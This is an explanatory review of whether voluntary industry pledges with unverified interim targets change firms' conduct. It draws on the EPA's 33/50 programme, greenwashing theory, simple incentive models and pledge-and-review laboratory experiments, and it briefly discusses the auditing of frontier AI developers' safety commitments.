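# Voluntary industry pledges with unverified interim targets: real action or only reputation?

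## Pledges, interim targets and verification

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to do something the law does not require. Companies often make such pledges together, through a trade association or at a government's invitation. The goal is usually years away, such as a 50 percent cut in toxic releases, a supply chain that involves no newly cleared forest, or net zero emissions by 2050. Many pledges therefore contain interim targets, which are dated steps towards the final goal. In 1991, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33 percent below the 1988 level by the end of 1992, and to 50 percent below it by the end of 1995. The EPA called the programme 33/50, and many researchers have since studied its results.

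It is hard to tell whether such pledges change what companies do or only how others see them. A company that signs a pledge may improve for other reasons, such as higher fuel prices, a new regulation or the replacement of an old plant that was already due. Releases of the chemicals covered by the EPA's 33/50 programme, for example, fell by more than the agency had asked for. Researchers still disagree about how much of that fall the programme caused, and some find that it caused none.

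### Who makes the promise and who checks it

Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, sort voluntary programmes by who writes the terms. In a public voluntary programme, such as 33/50, a government writes them and invites companies to join. In a negotiated agreement, the government and companies write them together. In a unilateral agreement, a trade association or the companies write them without direct government input. Findings about one type do not apply well to another. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, warns that experience with legally binding Dutch covenants, which serve goals the state had already set, may reveal little about a gentlemen's agreement whose goals are negotiable.

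Verification, strictly, means that someone the company does not control checks whether it met its target. People sometimes also use the word when a company checks itself, which is self-reporting. The EPA's inspector general found in the late 2000s that the agencies behind Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, relied on manufacturers to certify their own goods. Coglianese and Nash also cite research on a US Department of Energy registry in which participants reported cutting greenhouse gases while their emissions rose.

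A check by the industry's own association is an improvement, but the association answers to the companies it is checking and usually wrote the standard too. Harrison compares this to students setting and marking their own exam. An independent auditor removes that conflict of interest but may still check the wrong thing. Under the Canadian version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environment code, independent auditors checked whether a plant had every element of a management system, but not how much it polluted.

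Voluntary agreements have often left nothing for anyone to check. Harrison cites a European Commission study of 137 such agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep much of the relevant evidence confidential, often for good reason. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that more public disclosure cannot solve this, and that outside auditors need secure access to internal records, systems and staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out serious deception. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the two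 highest are not yet feasible. Two AI companies that each have "an external auditor" could therefore be checked to quite different degrees.

### What makes a target checkable

A verifiable milestone is an interim target precise enough that an outsider with the named data could tell whether the company met it. "We will substantially reduce our releases by mid-decade" fails this test. The 33/50 target passes because it names the chemicals, the starting year, the deadline and the size of the cut, and because American law already required plants to report their releases to a public inventory. But it passes only for the programme as a whole. To join, a company had to write to the EPA promising some reduction in some of the chemicals. It did not have to name a figure, so it could take part for years without a numerical target of its own. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot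 or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) points out that companies also faced no penalty for dropping out later.

European consumer law now comes close to setting a legal test of verifiability. A directive that has applied since 27 September 2026 requires companies that advertise their future environmental performance to have public, verifiable commitments and a realistic plan with resources behind it, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026). The plan must include "measurable and time-bound targets", as the database Climate Change Laws of the World words it. An independent expert must check progress regularly (the Commission suggests every year or two), and consumers must be able to see the findings. The test covers only environmental claims that companies make to consumers, so it excludes promises to governments and, in general, sustainability reports for investors.

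A milestone can also be an action. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six AI companies promised under the White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Outsiders can check at least the hiring if the companies name their auditors.

### Action, appearance and free riding

Substantive action is a change in conduct that requires money or effort and is relevant to the pledge's goal. Symbolic action is joining a pledge, making announcements or publishing reports without such a change. Outsiders can't always tell the two apart, since a company that intends to rebuild a plant may publish the same first-year plan as one that intends to do nothing.

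Greenwashing means giving a better impression of environmental conduct than the facts support. Koch and Denner (2025) note that researchers agree on this general idea but differ considerably on the exact definition. They differ, for example, on whether it requires intent. The *CSSN Working Paper 2021 on Assessing Greenwashing* (2021) includes communications that mislead "intentionally or not". This definition is more useful here because outsiders can compare a company's words with its conduct but can rarely establish what its board intended. A promise about 2045, however, gives them very little conduct to compare. The Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* recounts that Montgomery, Lyon and Barg coined "futurewashing" for this reason, to describe pledges of later action that may never come.

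A free rider is a member that benefits from a pledge's reputation but leaves the work of meeting it to others. This can happen whenever the public can see who has joined but not each member's results. It can also happen inside a single company. The EPA recognised a parent company as a 33/50 participant even if only one of its plants took part, so, as Vidovic and Khanna observe, the other plants could share the credit for that plant's cuts.

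### Additionality and selection effects

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the members of a pledge cut their emissions by 10 percent over five years, while comparable companies outside it cut theirs by 9 percent. The members will probably announce the 10 percent. But without the pledge, they would probably have made cuts similar to those of the other companies, so the pledge can be credited with at most one percentage point.

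That one point is an upper limit on the pledge's additionality, which is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the pledge. To measure additionality exactly, a researcher would need a number that nobody can observe: the cut the members would have made had they never joined. Call it C. The pledge's true effect is 10 − C. The comparison with non-members puts 9 in the place of C, and it gives the right answer only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Any difference between members and non-members that existed before they joined is a selection effect, and it gets mixed into the result:

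observed gap = additionality + selection effect

10 − 9 = (10 − C) + (C − 9)

If the members would have made a 10 percent cut without the pledge, C is 10, the pledge had no effect, and the whole gap between members and non-members is a selection effect. If C is 9.5, the pledge accounts for half a percentage point of the cut.

"At most" assumes that C is not below 9. Harrison describes an old dispute on this point, about energy conservation programmes of the 1970s. Some analysts argued that the people who join are those for whom the change is cheapest, so a comparison with outsiders makes the programme look more effective than it is. Keating replied that joiners may be the ones who most need the programme's help and would have done less than outsiders without it. In that case C might be 8 and the true effect two points. Harrison thinks Keating's worry applies mainly to programmes that pay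 subsidies. Where the reward is only recognition, companies that have already paid for the improvement are the most likely to join. Most industry pledges offer only recognition, so one point is a fair ceiling. A pledge might also push non-members to act, perhaps because they read it as a warning of regulation, and then the 9 percent would already include some of the pledge's effect.

Harrison reworked the EPA's own figures for the 33/50 programme. Total releases fell by 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, but the programme started only in 1991, and excluding earlier cuts reduces the fall to 40 percent. Companies that never joined made some of those later cuts. The members' share was 27 percent, and the amount by which they outperformed non-members was only 9 percent of the 1988 total.

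Between 1990 and 1995, members cut their releases by 55 percent and non-members by 36 percent, a gap of 19 points. Harrison's figures imply that members produced about 58 percent of the 1990 total, so on this comparison the programme could have reduced total releases by at most 11 percent (58 percent of 19). The number of members matters because a large effect on a few companies does little to reduce an industry's total. Harrison puts the real effect below 11 percent, partly because the companies that signed may have been those already inclined to cut. Two of the chemicals also fell under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, and accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990.

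The choice of base year can account for much of a reported reduction. Canada's ARET programme, which was similar to 33/50 but more ambitious, let each plant choose its own base year, as far back as 1988. A plant could pick a year in which it had polluted heavily and claim credit for cuts made long before the programme existed. Roughly half of the 67 percent reduction that ARET reported by 1998 predated its launch.

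Researchers can get closer to C, though no method is perfect. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used confidential census data on manufacturers to build a comparison group for two American climate programmes, because the decision to join may be correlated with the results. Asking companies what they would have done anyway is not much use because, as Harrison notes, a company that joined to keep regulators away has reason to persuade them that it has done a great deal and would carry on without being forced.

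### Four ways a target can end

By the deadline of an interim target, a company may have met the target, missed it, replaced it or stopped mentioning it. Finnair, the Finnish national airline, had a target for 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair did not mention the target in its financial statements when that year came. By then it had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

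To tell the four endings apart, an outsider needs the target's original wording and first- and final-year figures calculated by the same method. Usually the company holds all of this. Even under the American and Canadian reporting laws, plants could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant that changed its method could report lower releases without polluting less. Where no such law exists, the public may not learn of a missed target unless the company reports it. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that media coverage of a target's outcome was more likely to come from the company's own disclosure than from independent reporting.

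Replacing a target is also ambiguous. It can follow success, as it did for the German industry associations that promised in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent by 2005, had mostly done so by 2000, and then accepted stricter goals under government pressure. But a new target with a new base year can also hide a failure, and an outsider may have no way to convert one target into the other. Silence is more suspicious, since a company that hit its target would normally want people to know. It is also common, as Lu (2025) reports that the 2020 emissions targets of 320 out of 1,041 companies disappeared. But a merger or a change of management could also end the reporting, so silence alone does not show that a company missed its target.

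Even when everyone agrees that a target was a success, this does not prove that the pledge worked. An article in Resources, drawn from the case studies in the book *Reality Check*, examines the German cement industry, the only industry in that 1995 declaration with long enough records. Its fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate under the pledge as over the previous two decades, so the industry had promised to do roughly what it was already doing.

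### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the long-run evidence concerns pollution programmes and corporate climate targets, which are old enough for deadlines to have passed. Pledges against deforestation are useful to study because outsiders can observe cleared land without asking the companies. AI developers' safety pledges are a few years old, and the evidence on them consists mostly of documents.

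Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of the question. A theoretical model can show when a company would gain by joining and doing nothing, but not how many companies are in that position. Laboratory experiments remove selection effects by randomly assigning participants to different rules, but the participants are not companies and the stakes are small. Comparisons of members with non-members use real conduct and are the most direct way to estimate additionality, but they face the problems with C described above. Membership records show who joined and who left when a pledge became costly. Following a target to its deadline can establish which of the four endings it had, but reveals little about the cause.

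Scorecards mostly grade what companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers state which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. One framework got 0 percent for outside verification of its safeguards at deployment. In it, the company offered outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, but did not mention having anyone verify the safeguards. The company would have received the same score if it had such checks but had not written them down, and a company that did write them down would receive the same score whether or not it carried them out. Similarly, the revision history of a published commitment can show which promise a company weakened and when, but not whether the company had been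 keeping it.

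## Theories of why firms join pledges and when they keep them

A company considering a pledge must decide whether to sign and, if it signs, whether to do the promised work. A good reason for signing may not be a reason for doing the work. A small model with invented numbers shows how a company could choose to sign and then not follow through.

### Joining and delivering

Let R be the reputation a firm gains by joining, c the cost of delivering what it promised, q the chance that outsiders learn of a failure, and L the firm's loss if they do. R, c and L are in the same units, say millions of dollars. The firm has three options:

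- stay out, and gain 0
- join and deliver, and gain R − c
- join and do nothing, and gain R − qL

A member keeps its pledge if the expected loss from breaking it (qL, the chance of being caught times the resulting loss) exceeds the cost of keeping it (c). The reputation gained by joining (R) does not affect this choice, because a member has it either way. If R exceeds qL, a firm that joins and does nothing still does better than one that stays out.

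Now take R = 5, L = 20 and four firms whose costs of delivering are 1, 4, 8 and 12.

| Cost of delivering | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | joins and delivers (gains 4) | joins and delivers (gains 4) |
| 4 | joins, does nothing (gains 3) | joins and delivers (gains 1) |
| 8 | joins, does nothing (gains 3) | stays out |
| 12 | joins, does nothing (gains 3) | stays out |

At q = 0.1, a member that does nothing expects to lose 2, so all four firms join but only one does the work. At q = 0.5, the expected loss rises to 10, so only two firms join, and both do the work. The firm with a cost of 8 would do the work if it were a member, but it stays out because the reputation it would gain is worth only 5.

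Better checking has halved the membership and doubled the number of firms that deliver, so anyone who judged the pledge by its number of signatories would think it had got worse. The firm with a cost of 4 starts to deliver once q passes 0.2, while the idle firms leave only when q passes 0.25. Beyond that, more checking has no effect, because the size of R keeps the third firm out.

The pledge may not be the reason the firm with the lowest cost acted. If that firm's cost is 1 after subtracting any savings on fuel or materials, it would not have acted without the pledge. But outsiders cannot see c, and a small rise in fuel prices could turn a cost of 1 into a profit, in which case the firm would have acted anyway. The pledge at q = 0.1 would then have four members, one success and no additionality, and at q = 0.5 its only additionality would be the firm with a cost of 4.

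### What interim targets add

With only a final deadline, outsiders get one chance to catch a failure. If interim targets give them n independent chances, they catch it with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.1 and n = 3 this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The expected loss from doing nothing rises from 2 to 5.4, which is more than R and more than the second firm's cost. Two firms join and both deliver, just as they did at q = 0.5. Several poor checks can therefore do the work of one good one. (Two checks would fall just short here, with a probability of 0.19 and an expected loss of 3.8.)

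If q = 0, the formula gives zero for any n. If no outsider can tell whether a company met its targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, the company runs no more risk than if it had set none.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. If all three rely on the company's own report, a company that can hide a failure once can probably hide it three times. Outsiders may forgive an early miss more easily than a final one. If that made L only 5 for an interim target, the firm's expected loss from three checks at q = 0.1 would be just 1.4.

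Interim targets also help by bringing the loss closer. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss of 20 twenty years away counts as about 7.5 today. Even with q = 0.5, the threat is then worth less than 4, and all four firms would again join. A loss of 20 two years away still counts as about 18.

### Pledges as clubs

*The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) and *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treat a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is one that its owner can withhold from outsiders and that members can share without using it up, such as an uncrowded golf course. Here the club good is the programme's good name. In return, members mostly contribute the work the programme demands. Firms could announce their own environmental policies instead, but outsiders have less reason to believe them, because a firm can drop its own policy more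 easily than it can change a club's rules.

R was fixed in the four-firm example, but in club theory it depends on the members. More members make the club's name better known, although a club that everyone belongs to no longer singles out the leaders. If many members shirk, the name loses its value. Prakash and Potoski therefore look at both the standards members must meet and the "swords" that enforce them, which are outside audits, information disclosure and sanctions.

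If outsiders value a pledge at R = 5 however well it is checked, none of the four firms is better off with strict checks (q = 0.5) than with weak ones (q = 0.1), and three are worse off. An association run by its members would therefore choose weak checks. If outsiders instead value a well-checked pledge at 9, the firms gain 8, 5, 1 and 0 under strict checks, and the firm with a cost of 8 now finds it worthwhile to join and deliver. The two firms with the lowest costs would vote for strict checks and the other two against. So an industry may police itself, but only if outsiders value a checked promise noticeably more than an unchecked one.

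Outsiders may not reward firms for joining. Potoski and Prakash note that people who tell pollsters they favour green firms often leave it to others to reward them. Investors may also punish a chemical company for staying out of a programme that its competitors have joined, without rewarding the members. The incentive to join is the same, since the benefit of joining, R, is only the difference between being in and being out. But these investors are looking at the membership list and may not care what the programme checks.

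Because reputations change slowly, the sponsor of a club known for strict standards can also relax them quietly for a while before the club's reputation suffers. Some sponsors limit their own power to do this. The International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO 14001 standard covers environmental management, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members that worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members approve.

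The type of commitment firms make affects how easily outsiders can check it. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, contrast programmes in which firms aim for a result, such as the 33/50 programme's percentage cuts, with those in which firms adopt a management system, such as ISO 14001. Outsiders can follow progress towards a result, but they can confirm only that a management system exists, not how much it reduces pollution.

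The evidence on programme design fits club theory imperfectly. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even where the standards are strong. This shows that members can shirk, but it is weaker evidence of how many do. Nash's research on government-run clubs found that, oddly, the programmes offering the most relief from regulation tend to have the fewest members. Nash attributes this to the programmes' design. In the model's terms, an agency that offers a larger R may also demand a larger c.

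### Greenwashing under threat of audit

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models what a firm chooses to report when an activist might check. The firm has two activities, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability r and badly otherwise. When reporting, the manager knows each activity's outcome with probability θ, and may omit an outcome but cannot lie about it. The activist investigates any firm that reports one success and nothing else. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist proves it with probability α, in which case the firm loses P.

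The interesting case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. If a success is worth u to the firm and a failure d, the choice depends heavily on the ratio

η = αP / (u − d)

which is the expected penalty divided by the most that the firm could gain from hiding the failure. When η is 0, the manager always reports the success alone. When η is 1 or more, the manager never does. This is close to the comparison an idle member makes in the four-firm example, with αP in the place of qL and u − d in the place of R.

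But a manager who gives up greenwashing does not necessarily become open. When the penalty is high, a manager with one success and one failure reports both if r, the probability of success that investors expect, is below 1/(2 − θ), and reports nothing if it is above. If θ, the probability that the manager knows an activity's result, is 0.5, this threshold is 0.67. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so that a firm that reports one of each is worth 1. If investors expect activities to succeed 80 percent of the time, they value a silent firm at 1.33, because the manager may not have the results yet. The manager therefore stays silent. If they expect success only half the time, they value a silent firm at 0.67, and the manager is better off reporting both.

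Stronger pressure therefore makes firms with poor reputations more open and can silence firms with good ones. As some support for the first effect, Lyon and Maxwell cite Reid and Toffel, who found that firms in sectors such as oil and transport were more likely than others to report their emissions to an investors' disclosure project after facing shareholder resolutions. They offer weaker evidence for the second effect, such as interviews in which managers said they avoided publicising their good deeds. If the second effect is real, a well-regarded company might stop publishing its progress if it expected an audit. Better internal records would make it harder to stay silent, because investors who know that a manager has the data take silence for bad news.

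The model covers only part of what a pledge involves. Environmental outcomes in it are random, so the audit can change what a firm discloses but not its environmental performance. The activist also checks only facts that already exist, so α is close to zero for a promise about 2045. These limits may explain why Lyon, one of the model's creators, recalls in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public* that he had expected greenwashing to decline and instead saw "an explosion" of it.

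### Pledges that forestall regulation

Clubs reward members individually, but *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) examines a reward that a whole industry shares, which is avoiding a new law. Organising and campaigning for a law takes time and money. If an industry cleans up enough on its own, citizens who wanted the law may decide it is no longer worth the effort.

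Suppose a law would be worth $6 million to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them $4 million. They will campaign, for a net gain of $2 million. If the industry first makes improvements worth $3 million to them, the law would add only another $3 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they will not campaign. The industry avoids the law by providing half the benefit it would have brought, and citizens are also better off because they gain $3 million instead of $2 million. Lyon, in the magazine Regulation (2003), makes this point in general terms and adds that citizens can still use the resources they saved to press for stricter rules later.

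The good outcome depends on citizens being able to see the improvement. If the industry promises improvements worth 3 but delivers none, and nobody can check, the citizens give up their campaign and get nothing.

Such a pledge can reduce pressure for strict regulation. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek it. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

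Getting every company to join a pledge is difficult because, if the pledge prevents a new law, non-members are spared as well as members. Each firm would therefore rather leave the cleaning up to others. Trade associations can make participation compulsory, but members can still leave the work to each other. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical makers' association learned from a survey that the public trusted its industry about as little as the tobacco industry. It created Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

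Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat was higher. But members of these groups are also customers and neighbours, so firms may have been protecting their reputations as well.

Firms sometimes act voluntarily for reasons other than preventing regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them. Governments then tightened the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont benefited most because it was ahead in developing substitutes. Lyon also observes that voluntary programmes run by the American government, unlike those run by industry, tend to appear when no law is in prospect. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it within months, and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes.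 A firm that joins such a programme has no law to prevent, so under the theory that firms volunteer to avoid regulation, it has little reason to keep its promises. Such programmes may even do harm, because an industry that expects a friendly voluntary programme if a bill fails has more reason to fight the bill.

### Display and practice

In 1977 two American sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, offered an explanation that relies much less on calculation. They argued that organisations adopt plans, offices and procedures because the people around them consider these things proper, and having them brings legitimacy. Following them to the letter would often interfere with daily work, so organisations do what sociologists call decoupling: they keep the procedures for display, work differently in practice, and avoid inspecting that practice too closely.

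A gap between pledge and practice can arise without anyone intending it. A company may appoint a sustainability director and publish a sincere plan for net zero while still paying its plant managers bonuses for output. In the four-firm example, q was outside the firms' control, but here the company helps determine it, and a vague target or a missing audit helps maintain the appearance of commitment.

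Selective disclosure is related to decoupling but more deliberate, and researchers can measure it. In *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, Marquis and Toffel (2012) use the term for companies that appear transparent by reporting their relatively harmless impacts while hiding their true performance. A London School of Economics summary (LSE, 2016) describes research on thousands of companies in 46 countries between 2005 and 2008, which found that scrutiny from civil society and the spread of transparency norms were key influences on how much companies disclosed selectively. This finding fits the audit model and decoupling equally well, since both imply that outside attention matters.

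Some sociologists are more optimistic about norms. Potoski and Prakash describe the view that companies in the same industry teach one another proper conduct, and that shame or imitation keeps them to it. They add that some firms fail only because they lack the staff or the knowledge, which is common among small firms that join under pressure from a large customer. Raising q would only drive such a firm out, while training would lower its c.

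### The scrutiny model for the 33/50 programme

In the four-firm example, a member can at worst do nothing. *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement* (Zhang and Khanna, 2020) allows for the possibility that a member pollutes more than it did before it joined.

Joining a pledge relieves pressure on a firm. The public thinks better of members, and regulators with limited budgets shift inspections to other firms. Potoski and Prakash cite a finding that inspections of participants in the EPA's 33/50 program fell by 6.6 percent while those of non-participants rose by 8 percent, although the agency had promised participants no special treatment. But members also face scrutiny over whether they keep their promise, and Zhang and Khanna assume that this pressure rises steeply with emissions.

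In a simplified example with invented figures, joining lowers a plant's cost of emitting one more tonne by 2, staying out raises it by 1, and scrutiny of members adds 0.1 for every tonne the plant already emits. The cost of one more tonne therefore changes by −2 + 0.1e for a member emitting e tonnes.

| Plant's emissions | Change if it joins | Change if it stays out | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
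| 10 tonnes | −1 | +1 | emits more than before the programme |
| 25 tonnes | +0.5 | +1 | cuts, but by less than it would have outside |
| 40 tonnes | +2 | +1 | cuts by more than it would have outside |

Zhang and Khanna count the first two plants as free riders. The threshold between free riding and real effort is 30 tonnes here, and stronger scrutiny would lower it. Without extra scrutiny, the change is −2 for every member, so they all free-ride and emit more than before. This is the bleakest prediction any of the theories makes about unverified pledges. It depends on regulators and the public relaxing when a company signs, which seems plausible where the signature is all they can see.

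In this model, non-members face more pressure once a programme starts, so they cut too. The gap between members and non-members therefore understates what the programme achieved. Zhang and Khanna tested the model on data from the 33/50 programme and found free riders below the threshold in one of their two samples.

### The case for aspirational talk

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between a company's words and its conduct on corporate social responsibility (CSR) is not necessarily bad and may lead to improvement, even if the company never fully lives up to its words. They object to the idea that a promise is worth only as much as the action already behind it.

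The philosopher John Austin pointed out that some statements are themselves acts. A priest who pronounces a couple married brings the marriage about rather than describing it. A promise likewise creates a commitment, which exists even if the speaker later breaks it.

A public commitment can have effects that its makers did not plan. Critics who could previously say only that a company should do better can now quote its own goal. An engineer who wants money for new equipment can point to what the chief executive told the newspapers. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) sets aside whether the speaker is sincere, because sincerity does not decide whether the words have an effect. A company that signed only for the reputation could still be held to its word years later.

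On the aspirational view, a company that takes on a difficult goal will at first say more than it does, because such goals take years to reach. If critics treat every such gap as hypocrisy, companies will learn to promise only what they have already done. Lyon and Maxwell's model similarly predicts that penalties will silence some firms. The public loses nothing from that silence if talk has no consequences, but on the aspirational view it loses one of the means by which companies change.

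Emerald Publishing summarises a study in which Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. They told her that public statements prompted action inside their companies and made the companies answerable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". This is direct testimony about how statements lead to action, but it comes from people who work on CSR programmes, and interviews alone cannot show what the companies would have done without the statements.

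Christensen and colleagues criticise scholars who stress that talk is a form of action and so lose sight of how difficult it is to get from talk to action. What a promise leads to depends on how other people take it up, which the speaker cannot control. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes one way this goes wrong, in which employees start to scrutinise the company's claims, managers keep repeating them, and the growing tension makes people disengage.

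The four-firm example can account for most of this argument if its numbers can change after a firm joins. At q = 0.1, the firm with a cost of 4 does nothing. If its pledge leads employees to watch its conduct and speak up, q might rise to 0.25, and the firm would then deliver because it would expect to lose 5 otherwise. The disagreement is therefore about whether making a pledge increases scrutiny of the firm. A distant goal without interim steps is unlikely to increase it much, so those who believe in aspirational talk have almost as much reason as the sceptics to want checkable interim targets.

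### Where the predictions differ

All six theories are consistent with a pledge whose members improved, so improvement alone does little to show which theory is right. Their predictions differ more on which firms improve, when, and what happens as conditions change.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs | Members deliver where the programme audits, discloses and punishes, and shirk where it does not | Members of unpoliced programmes outperform similar firms outside |
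| Threat of audit | More scrutiny means less selective reporting, but also more silence from well-regarded firms | Scrutiny rises and selective reporting does not fall |
| Forestalling regulation | Effort rises and falls with the threat of a law | Members keep up costly efforts after the threat has gone |
| Decoupling | Pledges, offices and reports spread through an industry with little change in conduct | Firms with more elaborate commitments reliably perform better |
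| 33/50 scrutiny model | Heavy polluters gain from joining only if they cut, while lighter polluters relax | Light and heavy polluters respond alike |
| Aspirational talk | The gap between promise and conduct narrows over the years | The gap persists, or firms rewrite the promise to fit their conduct |

For pledges with unverified interim targets, timing is probably the most useful test of these theories. Club theory and the scrutiny model both imply that members will do little from the start. Firms that join to forestall a law may make a real effort early on, as long as citizens can see some of it, but that effort should fade when politicians lose interest. If the pledge works as aspirational talk, firms should do little at first and more later, as staff and critics take up the promise. A researcher who looked only at the first two or three years could easily mistake a slow success for a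 failure, or a brief effort for a lasting change.

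## Laboratory experiments on pledges and review

Researchers can test parts of these theories directly in a laboratory, because there they set the cost of keeping a promise, record every decision and randomly assign people to different rules.

### A game in which everyone can lose

In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common fund. Each payment benefits the whole group but returns less to the payer than it costs, so a player does best by keeping everything while the others pay. In some versions, if the fund falls short of a threshold, all players risk a large loss, including those who paid.

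The game is useful for studying pledges because players can first announce how much they intend to pay but don't have to pay it. Companies in a joint pledge are in a similar position if a scandal or a strict new law would hurt the whole industry, no matter which company caused it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, modelled their game on the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own climate targets and then review one another's progress. Each group had five players, and each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip paid in gave each of the five players €0.05. If the group paid in 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Every chip beyond 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100 chips. A group had only 25 of the cheap black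 chips, so it had to pay in some red ones to reduce the risk at all.

Once a group has passed 50, paying in another red chip costs its owner €1. Each player, including the owner, gains €0.45, made up of €0.05 plus a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing €20, which is worth €0.40. The group as a whole gains €2.25, but the owner loses money. If everyone paid in everything, each player would end up with €24, including a fixed €19 that players cannot pay in. If everyone followed their own interest, each would end up with €14.50.

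### Promises rose more than payments

The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and paid in two rounds. The target and the pledges were not binding, and everyone saw everyone else's figures after each stage. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of payment, or after the second round. The grades did not affect earnings. The experiment involved 195 students in 39 groups.

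In every version of the experiment, groups on average pledged less than their target and paid less than they pledged. Without a review, players proposed targets of about 79 chips. Players who expected a review after the pledges or after the final payment proposed targets about 13 chips higher. They also pledged more, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Payments were not clearly higher when the review came after the pledges or between the two rounds.

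When the review came at the end, groups paid 19 percent more than groups without a review, and their average risk of the loss was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. Players saw the grades only after they had paid, so any effect must have come from expecting to be graded. But if reviews made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in nine. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review is more likely to affect targets and pledges than payments. With about ten groups per version, however, their experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on payments.

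Low pledges predicted what players paid better than high pledges did. Players who pledged little almost always paid little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes paid a lot and sometimes very little.

### Later experiments with other rules

Koch (2024), in *Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior*, reports a larger experiment with the same grading scale. The 780 students, in groups of four, made one pledge and then played five rounds with no loss threshold. Players could pay in up to 20 units a round, and each unit cost them either 0.6 or 1.8 points. In some groups everyone had the same cost, and in others two players had the low cost and two had the high cost. Some players learned their cost only after pledging, as a company may promise a cut before it knows what the technology will cost.

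| Costs in the group | Average pledge, without and with review | Average payment, without and with review |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all, known when pledging | 12.9 and 13.6 | 11.6 and 12.8 |
| Mixed, known when pledging | 13.4 and 12.9 | 9.0 and 11.8 |
| Same for all, unknown when pledging | 12.4 and 14.3 | 10.3 and 13.7 |
| Mixed, unknown when pledging | 12.2 and 13.1 | 10.6 and 11.9 |

Payments were higher with review in all four rows, but the increase was statistically clear only in the second and third. These results are somewhat more favourable to review than Barrett and Dannenberg's. Review made no clear difference to pledges or payments in the last row, which is the most like an industry, where costs differ and are uncertain when companies sign. In the published version, *Making and breaking promises*, Koch and Lange (2026) are sceptical that peer review can sustain voluntary cooperation.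 One problem was that players graded mostly by the amount paid. In mixed groups, a player whose costs were three times as high got no better grade for the same payment.

A pledge can also fail when everyone keeps it. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had 371 participants play in groups of three. Each player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned more by producing more. But each could lose the round's earnings in a disaster, with a probability of (total group production / 100)². If all three followed their own interest, each would produce 25.8 units and the risk would be 60 percent. The group would do best if each produced 19.2 units, which would lower the risk to 33 percent.

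After three ordinary rounds, players in some groups could pledge a production limit for the next three rounds, vote on the set of pledges and then decide individually whether to join. In the version without penalties, players joined 85 percent of the time, and members kept within their limits 90 percent of the time. Yet average production was 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in groups that made no pledges. The average limit was 25.4 units, and only a third of the pledges were below what the player had produced before. An industry association could therefore have truthfully reported 90 percent compliance even though the pledges had not reduced production.

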